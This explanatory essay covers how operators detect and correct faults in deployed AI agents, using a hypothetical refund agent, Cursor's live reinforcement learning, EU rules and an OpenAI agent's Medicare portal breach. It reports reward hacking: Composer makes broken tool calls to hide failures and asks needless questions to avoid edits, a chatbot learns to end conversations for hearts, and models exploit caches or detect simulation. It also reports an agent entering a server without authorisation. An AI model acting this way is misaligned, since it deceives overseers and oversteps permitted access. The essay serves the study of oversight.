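Outsiders had trouble checking Anthropic's diagnosis and fix. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports one user's claim that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and that a workaround improved results. InfoQ treats the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's experience without a comparison is weak evidence. In a larger independent audit of 6,852 session files, Stella Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Her finding is consistent with Anthropic's account but can't distinguish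 the effects of the three causes.

### Reproducing the failure and keeping it as a test

Before testing a repair, the retailer should reproduce the failure by replaying the kettle request with the old version and checking that the agent again counts 34 days and denies the refund. If the old version approves the request, the replay differs from the original conditions in some way that matters, and a success with the new version doesn't show that the repair worked. Anthropic's internal experiments created this kind of difference.

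A few clean runs are weak evidence that an intermittent fault has been fixed. If the old version fails on 20% of attempts, the retailer needs 14 clean runs before the chance of an unfixed version passing them all falls below 5%.

After the repair, the kettle request becomes a regression test, which the retailer runs on every future release, including small edits to the prompt. It needs neighbouring cases too:

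- a request made exactly 30 days after delivery, which the agent should approve
- a request made 31 days after delivery, which it should deny
- a request with no delivery date, which it should pass to staff

If the retailer tested only the kettle case, an agent that approved everything would pass. The retailer should also keep these cases out of the training data, because a model that has memorised them may still fail on similar requests.

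Testing a repair only on known failures won't show what it breaks elsewhere. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains small language models on their own mistakes. The training data combines corrected failures, similar-looking cases with a different right answer, and 10–20% old material to preserve what the model had already learned. For the refund agent, the similar-looking cases would include late parcels whose 30 days really had passed.

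The system then compares the new model with the old one on a separate set of examples. It accepts the new model only if it gets at most two examples wrong that the old model got right. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number because a percentage would allow more new errors as the test set grew, and because even one systematic new fault deserves investigation. On their benchmark of synthetic logs, the full system improved or preserved performance in all seven scenarios, while simple retraining lowered it by up to 43 points. They built both the system and the benchmark, so the result needs independent confirmation.

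A limit of two would be too strict for an agent whose answers vary between runs. In the earlier replay of 500 refund requests, 18 gave mixed results. If the retailer ran the unchanged agent twice, about four requests would go from right to wrong by chance, so the agent would usually fail the test. The retailer could instead count a request as broken only if the old version got it right in all five runs and the new version got it wrong in at least three. The scorecard's ban on refunds to strangers would still apply.

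### Releasing in stages and crediting the right change

Even a repair that passes these tests may behave differently with live customers. In a staged release, the retailer gives the new version to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then half, and returns to the old one if errors exceed a limit it set in advance. It should assign each customer, not each request, to a version so that nobody switches versions during a conversation.

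The size and length of each stage depend on the fault. At 1% of traffic, the new version would handle only about five late-parcel requests a day, so it would need nine days to collect the 44 requests from the earlier calculation. At 10%, it would collect them in a day. The 1% stage can still catch crashes and obvious payment mistakes before they affect many people. A short trial can miss faults that develop slowly. For example, a 30-minute test of Claude Code could not have included a session that had been idle for an hour.

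Combining several changes in one release makes it hard to know which one helped. In *Closing the Auto-Research Loop*, Wu and Hsieh (2026) describe AI agents that propose and test changes to the search ranking of Trip.com, an online travel company. The agents measure each change on seven days of unseen data, then keep or revert it. In live tests, however, the company releases many changes together, so Wu and Hsieh can't credit a live improvement to any one of them, and they make no claim about their best model's live effect.

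A combined release can also hide a harmful change. Suppose the retailer's date repair removes 100 errors a day, and a new instruction for reading photographs adds 60. Released together, they reduce daily errors from 400 to 360, and the team keeps both. Without the new instruction, the agent would make only 300. The retailer can separate the effects by giving a quarter of its traffic to each combination:

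| Version | Errors in 2,500 requests |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 100 |
| Date repair only | 75 |
| Photo instruction only | 115 |
| Both changes | 90 |

The two groups with the date repair have 165 errors in total, and the two without it have 215. For the photo instruction, the totals are 205 with it and 175 without. Every request therefore helps measure both changes, though the retailer would need several days of data to rule out chance for the smaller effect. Testing every combination of ten changes would require 1,024 groups, so large companies have a practical reason to test changes separately on old data and only the bundle on live traffic.

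Reverting too quickly can also be a mistake. One of Trip.com's new designs initially did worse than the model it was meant to replace. The agents then found that the old training settings didn't suit it, and it did better with a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Wu and Hsieh also warn against keeping a change just because it improved the score. Some faulty code did so, including a change that unintentionally made the model larger. Wu and Hsieh recommend that people inspect the code as well as the result.

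### When errors would have fallen anyway

A useless repair can appear to work if the retailer makes it after an unusually bad week. Suppose staff review 200 random requests a week, and the agent's true error rate stays at 4%. They would find eight errors in an average week, but 13 or more in about three weeks a year by chance. If the team changes the prompt only after such a week, it will typically have seen about 14 errors, and it should expect eight the next week even if the new prompt does nothing. The error rate would then appear to have fallen by over 40%.

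Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also affects tests built from failures. In one run of the 500 replayed requests, the agent would get about 20 wrong. If the retailer reran only those 20 with no repair, about four would come out right. A team that tested only the new version might attribute those four to the repair.

The paired comparison described earlier avoids this if it uses new requests. The old version can process them without sending any decisions, so its known fault doesn't affect customers. If that isn't possible, the retailer can compare the weeks after the repair with a long earlier period instead of the week that prompted the repair.

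Last, the retailer should check whether the date repair improved outcomes. It should compare denials of late parcels with the carrier's delivery dates, and check whether valid complaints have fallen among decisions of the same age. It should also check refunds paid after the true 30-day limit. The retailer should keep the case open until at least 2 May, when requests from 2 April will have had 30 days to produce complaints.

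### Repair and appeal for the people affected

If the date fault caused 100 wrongful denials a day from 3 March to 2 April, the retailer still owes refunds to about 3,000 people after fixing it. If a quarter of them never complain, 750 will go unpaid unless the retailer looks for them. It can search its decision records for late parcels, recalculate the days from delivery, and send the refunds without requiring an appeal.

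Appeals are still necessary because customers know things the records don't contain. The reviewer needs authority to change the decision and access to evidence the agent lacked. The retailer should also set a deadline for its answer and link each result to the original decision, so that engineers can find groups of similar appeals.

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. These may include loan refusals, but probably not decisions about a $40 refund. When the law allows such a decision, people can generally ask for human review and contest the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of such decisions when they rely on certain high-risk systems.

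### Corrective duties in the EU and the US

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. An operator may be both. A bank's credit-scoring model is a high-risk system.

A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. People who oversee the system must be able to stop it, and deployers must suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties.

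| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Corrective action and human oversight for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitoring after release, and reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |

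The date in the third row is not entirely clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring and reporting duties as applicable since August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and it is uncertain how far the duties are enforceable before those rules apply.

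Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. This could discourage useful corrections, because a provider that redesigns an old system takes on duties it could avoid by leaving the system alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths and violations of fundamental rights. A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. According to the law firm Freshfields, draft guidance would make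 a deployer responsible for the provider's duties if the deployer can't reach the provider within 24 hours.

After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If an investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, the provider must tell the authorities first. An engineer who overwrites a faulty model to protect users may destroy evidence of those causes, so it's safer to block the system and keep an exact copy of the faulty version.

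In the United States, a major change to an approved medical device normally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which discourages frequent retraining. Under a law passed in December 2022, manufacturers can instead seek approval for future changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's 2024 guidance, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks.

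For example, the maker of a haemorrhage detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test data and the lowest acceptable sensitivity and specificity. If a retrained version passed, the maker could release it without another application. The plan wouldn't cover a version that failed or one meant to detect a different condition. The retailer could similarly let engineers release small repairs that pass set tests, but allow only managers to change the refund policy.

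### The Medicare portal

Sometimes only an outsider can correct a problem, and the operator's most urgent task is to tell them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delays that followed from documents released to parliament.

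| Date in Australia | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 or more |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 1 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 4 |

The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the breach. The agent had run commands on the server without a password, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. But the vulnerability remained open throughout, and OpenAI couldn't close it by changing its own agent.

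The longest delay was in discovering the breach. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. The records made this possible, but nothing had alerted the company in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it then held back a detailed account because it wanted to finish investigating first. It accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

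A 15-day limit like the EU's, counted from 12 August, would have required a first report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because the 15 days begin only when the company learns of the incident.

OpenAI sent its warning to a public inbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the inbox often received hoaxes. An operator whose agents act on other organisations' systems needs a faster way to reach those organisations, such as calling their security teams. The operator can still delay publication until the owner has closed the vulnerability, since a public announcement could help attackers. The government went beyond repairing the flaw and chose a lasting correction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that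 the responsible minister asked for the old portal's data to move to the government's better-protected open-data site.

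## Running loops that correct within seconds or hours

The Medicare portal stayed exposed for 88 days because every step depended on people noticing something and passing it on. Fast loops avoid that wait by letting software make the correction, usually based on a substitute signal. Some loops only contain harm by holding back a decision, capping payments or switching the agent off, and leave the agent unchanged. Others change the model or its choices so it acts differently next time. These learning loops are riskier because a bad correction can affect how the agent handles every later request, while a mistaken containment rule delays some customers.

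### Sending doubtful cases to people

Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of letting the system decide it. Suppose the retailer defers the 10% of requests where the agent's confidence is lowest, or 1,000 a day, and reviewers catch 75% of the errors in them. The benefit depends on how many of the agent's 400 daily errors are among those 1,000 cases.

| Share of all errors in the deferred cases | Errors reviewers see | Errors they catch | Errors that remain |
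|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, because confidence carries no information | 40 | 30 | 370 |
| 40% | 160 | 120 | 280 |
| 78%, as in the earlier scorecard | 312 | 234 | 166 |

In every row, the review takes about 83 staff hours a day, which costs $2,500 at $30 an hour. Each caught error saves $40, so catching 120 errors saves $4,800 and catching 30 saves $1,200. To break even, the retailer must catch about 63 errors, so the deferred cases must include at least 21% of all errors. The retailer should therefore measure discrimination (whether the agent is more confident when it is right) before hiring reviewers.

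The retailer can't know which of a day's requests the agent will be least confident about until the day is over, so it needs a cutoff based on earlier traffic, such as 80% confidence. A fixed cutoff can send reviewers more requests than they can handle. If the carrier changes its date format and the agent becomes unsure about 3,000 requests, staff would need 250 hours to handle them. The surge is a useful warning, but the retailer also needs a rule for the requests reviewers can't get to in time. Telling customers to expect a delay is safer than letting the agent decide the cases it is least sure of.

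Deferral wouldn't have helped the kettle customer, because the agent was confident in its wrong day count. Deferral also leaves the agent just as likely to make 400 errors tomorrow, unless someone uses the reviewers' corrections to change it.

### Spending limits and automatic stops

A spending limit works without anyone judging whether a particular refund is right. The agent approves 8,000 refunds a day at about $40 each, or roughly $13,300 an hour. Suppose the payment system pays out at most $20,000 in any hour. If a fault adds a zero to every amount, the agent will reach the limit in about ten minutes. A second limit, which blocks any refund above the price the customer paid, would stop the first bad payment.

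An hourly spending limit can also stop an agent that is working correctly. Refund requests might double after Christmas, so the retailer should let the limit rise with the number of requests. No spending limit would detect an agent that started denying every refund, because spending would fall.

The retailer therefore needs a separate stop for denials. In a typical hour, the agent handles 417 requests and denies about 83, and chance alone will rarely push that above 110. The software could stop the agent when it has denied 125 of the last 417 requests. If a fault raised the denial rate from 20% to 50%, the agent would stop after about 140 requests, or 20 minutes. The date fault added only about four wrongful denials an hour, so it would never trigger the stop. Automatic stops are for sudden, large faults, and the cumulative-sum chart described earlier is better for small ones.

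When the agent stops, requests should wait for staff, because approving or denying them all by default would create a new fault. An automatic rollback restores the previous version, but that version will fail too if the carrier caused the problem. The software should therefore roll back once and then stop. Otherwise, it could keep switching between two failing versions.

### Bandits

The simplest loop that learns from each result is a contextual bandit, named after the slot machine. The Decision Service used this method to choose news articles. Suppose the refund agent needs evidence of damage and can ask for a photograph, a short form or a video call. The loop has four steps:

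1. Note the context, such as the product and whether the customer is on a phone.
2. Choose one of the three options.
3. Record a reward of 1 if the customer supplies usable evidence within an hour, and 0 otherwise.
4. Update the estimated success rate of that option in that context.

The reward shows only how well the chosen option worked, not how well the other two would have. The system therefore has to balance using the best option so far against trying the others. Suppose photographs really succeed 60% of the time, forms 50% and video calls 40%. After ten tries of each, photographs happen to have worked four times, forms six times and video calls three times. A system that always picks the option with the best record would now choose forms. Their observed success rate would fall towards 50%, but that is still above the 40% recorded for photographs, so the system would never try photographs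 again.

If the system instead chose at random for 10% of requests, it would try photographs more often, and they would eventually overtake forms. Evidence would then arrive from 59% of customers, compared with the 60% possible without random choices. More refined methods reduce this small loss by experimenting less as evidence accumulates.

### Cursor Tab

The Tab feature in Cursor's code editor suggests a developer's next change, which the developer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the model on whether developers accepted its suggestions. It used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor learns the result of each suggestion within moments.

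In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the developer accepts, then

expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion is therefore worth showing only if p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also accounted for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other parts of the code.

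An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its suggestions. Jackson and his co-authors cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each situation on 11 features and showed no suggestion when the score was below 15%. Such a filter limits the harm, but the main model keeps producing the same bad suggestions, which Cursor wanted to prevent.

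The training method, called policy gradient, adjusts the model in this direction:

update = average of (reward × the change that would make the action more likely)

The average has to be taken over the current model's actions, weighted by how often it takes them. Suppose an old version of Tab offers ten-line suggestions, and the data show that developers prefer shorter ones. An update cuts suggestions to four lines, which developers like. A second update on the same data might cut them to one line, because those data still reflect developers' reactions to ten-line suggestions. Only data from the new version would show that four lines was short enough.

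Reweighting the old data, as in the hospital monitoring described earlier, works poorly when the new model often does what the old one rarely did, because a few cases then get very large weights. Cursor instead released new versions throughout the day, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release each one and gather the data for the next step.

In September 2025, Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. If developers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The gain was almost entirely in fewer interruptions. The accept rate also doesn't measure whether the code worked.

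### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands to complete a whole request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for it, which Cursor announced in March 2026:

1. Collection: software in the editor records how users respond to the current version, in sessions that add up to billions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).
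2. Reward: Cursor converts those responses into reward signals.
3. Update: the training system adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Evaluation: the new version runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
5. Release: if the results are good, the new version goes live and the next collection begins.

The cycle takes about five hours. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users.

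| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes, dates or margins of error. Cursor also chose which measures to publish, which is probably a bigger concern than chance. If 80% of edits stayed in the code before, detecting a relative rise of 2.28% would take about 7,300 independent cases per group by the formula used earlier for the refund agent, which should be easy for a company with Cursor's traffic. The first measure is still better evidence than Tab's accept rate because it reflects what developers did after they had seen the edit, though code that stays in place may contain a bug nobody has found.

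Cursor uses live sessions because simulated ones differ from real work. Jackson and colleagues say a developer's computer is much easier to simulate than the developer. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect a simulated environment and use tricks there that it wouldn't use in production.

Live training also has disadvantages. In simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If it succeeds in 12 of 16 attempts, the task is clearly feasible and the other four attempts were poor. A live user makes each request once, so a rejection could mean a bad edit or an impossible request. According to Jackson and colleagues, the live signal is noisy enough to need large batches. A strange answer also reaches someone trying to work, whereas in simulation it only wastes computing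 time. Cassano says a model has to be good before live training can begin, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Cursor therefore still does most of its training in simulation.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal by means the designers did not intend. Cursor describes two cases in Composer's live training.

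In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken call avoided the penalty by removing the example from the data, so it was the better choice on any task with less than a 50% chance of success. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. Cursor doesn't explain how it found the problem.

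This is a form of selective labels, like the retailer's denied refunds, except that training rewarded Composer for hiding its likely failures.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky, because part of its reward came from its edits and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Some questions are useful, since developers often leave out details, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. According to Jackson and colleagues, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, but hasn't published the new version.

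Tab also received zero reward when it showed no suggestion, which was appropriate because a missing suggestion barely inconveniences the developer. But a developer who asks Composer for an edit and gets a question still has no edit. The refund agent could also learn to ask questions instead of deciding if the retailer penalised wrong decisions but not delays. It would keep requesting another photograph, and customers who gave up would never be counted as errors.

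### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that cheating is harder to sustain there. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, with no outside check on that score. Real users object because they want working code, so each hack becomes a bug report. If the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

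Most of the argument depends on that "if". Both of Composer's hacks worked because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Cursor says it found the clarifying questions through its own monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints. Users may well have been annoyed, but their annoyance didn't affect the reward in a way that corrected the behaviour.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best independent test. Researchers at Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They built a model to predict whether a message would get a heart, then used its predictions as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

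| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Responses containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The chatbot therefore learned to end conversations. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed something unclear. The researchers found the problem by reading the responses. User feedback didn't expose it, because users gave this version the most hearts.

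Hearts had looked like a sound signal beforehand because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later. Across ten earlier chatbots, the predicted and actual changes in hearts also had a correlation of 0.95. But nobody had trained those chatbots to earn hearts, so the correlation couldn't show whether hearts would remain a reliable signal once a model was optimising for them.

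This result may not hold for Cursor, because Han and colleagues trained on stored reactions and did not update the chatbot every few hours, so users had no chance to correct it by giving fewer hearts. Giving a heart also has no consequences for the user, while a developer who keeps bad code has to deal with the problems it causes. But the study shows that real users can reward a hack for as long as a test lasts, and that people looking only at the reward may not notice.

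*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, partly supports Cursor's argument. The team calls user feedback the most faithful signal for coding agents, and a relatively robust one, because users judge whether the work was useful. Training on user interactions that people had labelled as good, neutral or bad raised the share of tasks solved on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%, though this was not a live loop either. The team also concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves, which would mean that Cursor has to keep updating its reward function.

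Developers can catch more cheating in simulated training than Cursor's comparison suggests. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two cases that the company found through automated monitoring of simulated runs. In one, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, and in the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. The Qwen Team also checked how its agents reached their solutions, as well as whether the tests passed. With this monitoring and better task filtering, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%.

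Cursor responded to a hack by penalising broken tool calls, which is reasonable because software can identify them with certainty. If detection is less reliable, a penalty may teach the model to hide the behaviour. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore leave the reward for a detected hack unchanged and repair the training environment so that the hack stops working. In 20 controlled experiments, this reduced reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. An operator can't change how its customers behave in the same way, but it can fix its own data collection, as Cursor did when it stopped discarding broken calls.

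### What later updates add

Cursor's evaluation step depends partly on CursorBench, which uses tasks from its own engineers' sessions. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) said that using these tasks completely avoided contamination of the training data. In July, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* disclosed that an earlier copy of the company's code had accidentally entered the training data for Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceXAI, giving the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. A five-hour loop needs a release test that the model hasn't seen, and Cursor's precautions didn't guarantee one, though the leak doesn't invalidate Composer's earlier results. The Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5 announcements report no new results from live training.

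Tasks are also getting longer. In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor says it weighted the training of a later model, Grok 4.7, toward problems that take many hours. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished piece of work. Cassano says the interval between live updates will therefore have to grow again.

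A single score for a long task also makes it hard to tell which steps went wrong. If one of an agent's hundreds of tool calls names a tool that doesn't exist, the final reward barely changes. When training Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, then trained the model to act more as it had with the hint when the hint was absent. This works for mistakes that someone can locate, but a poor design choice early in a project may be much harder to find.

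### What a fast loop can learn

Fast loops work best for learning about effects that are frequent, local, quick to appear, and traceable to one decision. Tab's suggestions meet all four conditions, but a day-long coding task meets few.

| What the operator wants to know | When the signal arrives | Can it be traced to one decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer accept this suggestion? | Seconds | Yes |
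| Does the customer send a usable photograph? | Within an hour | Yes |
| Did a long coding task go well? | Hours | Only with difficulty |
| Did the agent wrongly deny this refund? | Weeks, or never | Yes, once someone has checked |
| Do strict denials drive customers away? | Months | Rarely |

If the retailer copied Composer's cycle and retrained the refund agent on complaints every five hours, the agent would decide about 2,080 requests and make about 83 errors between updates. Customers would eventually report around 42 of those errors, but if half of the remaining complaints arrive every seven days, as in the earlier pattern, fewer than one would arrive before the next update. The only plentiful signal would be whether customers seemed pleased, and an agent trained on that would learn to approve every request. The retailer can use a bandit to choose how the agent asks for photographs,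 but should not use one to decide who gets a refund.

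## Running loops that take weeks or months, and using them to govern the fast ones

The retailer can tell whether the agent should have paid a customer only after complaints, card disputes and warehouse inspections have come in and someone has judged them. A slow loop uses this kind of evidence to make corrections. It takes weeks to years and usually depends on people, who can also question things that no fast loop should change, such as the 30-day rule.

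### Retraining, new rules, reviews and holdouts

Suppose the retailer retrains its agent every month and gives each request 30 days to produce a complaint. The training set it builds on 1 June can include April's requests but not May's, because most of May's could still lead to complaints. If training, testing and a staged release take two weeks, the new version goes live on 15 June, having learned from decisions that are 46 to 75 days old. If the carrier changed its date format in May, the July version is the first that can learn from the resulting errors.

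Staff can revise a written rule more quickly than a model, and they can read exactly what changed. A revised rule can also cover requests that are too rare for retraining to have much effect on how the model handles them.

An incident review examines why a fault happened and why nobody caught it sooner. In the kettle case, engineers know that the agent counted from dispatch. A review would also cover why no test included a late parcel, why the retailer had to learn of the fault from a customer, and whether other rules use the dispatch date. The findings may lead to corrections outside the agent, such as a weekly comparison of denials with the carrier's records.

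A holdout that lasts for months can measure late effects, such as customers gradually shopping elsewhere, that no single decision or complaint would reveal.

### Revising rules after five similar errors

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Policy*, describe a slow loop at a large Chinese logistics company. Their system recommends whether to approve or reject appeals about who is liable for damaged parcels. It works like this:

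1. The system recommends a decision on each case.
2. A human auditor, who would have checked the case anyway, makes the final decision.
3. Software collects the cases on which they disagreed and groups them by cause, such as a missing rule, a wrong rule, or two rules that conflict.
4. When five errors share a cause, the team revises the rules, usually changing one or two.
5. The team tests the revision on past cases.

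The auditors' decisions give the team labels without extra work. The retailer lacks this advantage because its staff review only about 200 of the day's 10,000 requests. A fault that causes ten errors a day would appear in a random sample of 200 about once every five days, so collecting five examples would take about 25 days.

Zha and colleagues report a 22-day deployment covering 3,349 cases. But that number combines three test sets, and the team drew two of them before the 22 days began.

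| Test set | Accuracy if the system approved everything | Accuracy of the final rules |
|---|---|---|
| 993 cases used to develop the rules | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| 1,462 separate cases from just before the 22 days | 76.6% | 77.3% |
| 894 recent cases, some of which prompted new rules | 74.6% | 76.8% |

The language model that the rules replaced had scored 72.7% on the development cases, so the rules improved accuracy there by almost 7 points. But approving every appeal would also have beaten the old model. On the separate cases, which give the fairest test, the final rules scored 77.3% (95% confidence interval 75.3% to 79.3%), only 0.7 points better than approving everything. An earlier version of the rules had scored 77.0% on these cases, a difference of about four cases.

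Accuracy also obscures the rules' benefit, which is finding cases to reject. The final rules found 29% of the cases the auditors rejected, whereas a system that approves everything would find none. About half of the system's rejections were right.

Even these figures may be too favourable, because the auditors saw the system's recommendation before they decided. Like the radiologists who could see a detector's result, they may have followed it when it was wrong. Zha and colleagues consider this the most important caveat and suggest having auditors judge some cases without seeing the recommendation.

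The loop did uncover a fault that would have been hard to predict. During development, the team refined the rules in eight rounds, each with 10 to 20 new cases. In round 3, it added a rule to reject any case whose record showed a code for shared liability. Accuracy was 90% in round 4 but fell to 70% in round 5. The company's software displays the current code, which a reviewer may have changed while handling the appeal, so the rule was treating a result of the review as if it had been recorded beforehand. The team rewrote the rule to check what the reviewer had done, and accuracy returned to 90%.

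A practitioner later replaced all 62 rules with a four-rule decision tree without first testing it on past cases. Average accuracy across five models fell from 78.9% to 66.8% on the development cases, and from 75.1% to 67.5% on 40 other cases. This is a strong reason to test every revision, but the evidence for the team's automatic test is weaker. In a version of the loop run by language models, the test undid any revision that lowered accuracy by more than 2% on a batch of 15 cases. It didn't improve the approve-or-reject decisions, and it lowered accuracy at categorizing cases by about 5 points. With 15 cases, one extra error lowers accuracy by almost 7 points, so the test could easily have rejected good revisions by chance.

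Zha and colleagues suggest that high-confidence cases could eventually skip human review. But on a set of 139 cases, the system assigned high confidence to 70% of its right decisions and 64% of its wrong ones. Skipping review for those cases would hide almost two thirds of the errors, and the loop would no longer receive the labels needed to find them.

### A three-month cycle at NVIDIA

In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) improved an assistant that answers NVIDIA employees' questions about subjects such as holidays, benefits and company policies. They followed IBM's cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing.

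**Monitor.** Over three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. The assistant received about 2,000 queries a week, so employees rated roughly 5% of its answers.

**Analyse.** The team found 26 routing errors among the 495 thumbs-down. In one, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the part of the assistant that handles public holidays instead of the part that handles company policies. The team also read 250 cases manually and estimated from them that the assistant had rephrased the query badly in about 16 of the 495. In one case, it expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" when it stood for "Real Estate & Site Services".

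**Plan.** For routing, the team combined 729 existing examples with 32 corrected ones. For rephrasing, it picked four real errors and had a large language model generate 5,000 similar examples.

**Execute.** The team trained smaller models to replace the ones that routed and rephrased queries.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Routing accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Routing time | 0.26 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
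| Rephrasing accuracy | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Rephrasing time | 1.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

The new models are a tenth the size of the old ones, so they cost much less to run. They also cut about one second from the average response time of around 12 seconds. It's less clear whether employees got better answers. The routing test contained only about a dozen corrected cases, which left little room to show an improvement. The rephrasing test used generated queries similar to the training data. With about 500 queries, its 3.7-point gain could be due to chance unless the two models gave different results on only a few of them.

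A model judge helped find the routing errors. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors. Shukla and colleagues report that it detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, but 77% is also the share of its flags that were false alarms, so the figure may be a mistake.

The larger limitation is that the two repairs, even if they worked perfectly, would resolve only about 42 of the 495 thumbs-down. Shukla and colleagues suspect that the steps that find, rank and combine documents need more work. The team chose problems that it could trace to one component and fix by training. That is a sensible way to start a slow loop, but it may not fix what bothers users most.

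### Questioning the goal

A thermostat set to 68°F turns on the heating when the room gets cold, but it can't determine whether 68 is the right temperature. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, uses this example to explain two ways organisations learn. In single-loop learning, people correct errors without questioning the underlying goal or policy, while in double-loop learning they question it too. The education site infed's profile *Chris Argyris* quotes the definitions that Argyris and Donald Schön gave in 1978.

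Fixing how the refund agent counts days is single-loop learning. In double-loop learning, the retailer would ask whether 30 days is a fair limit, or whether it should judge the agent by how much money it saves.

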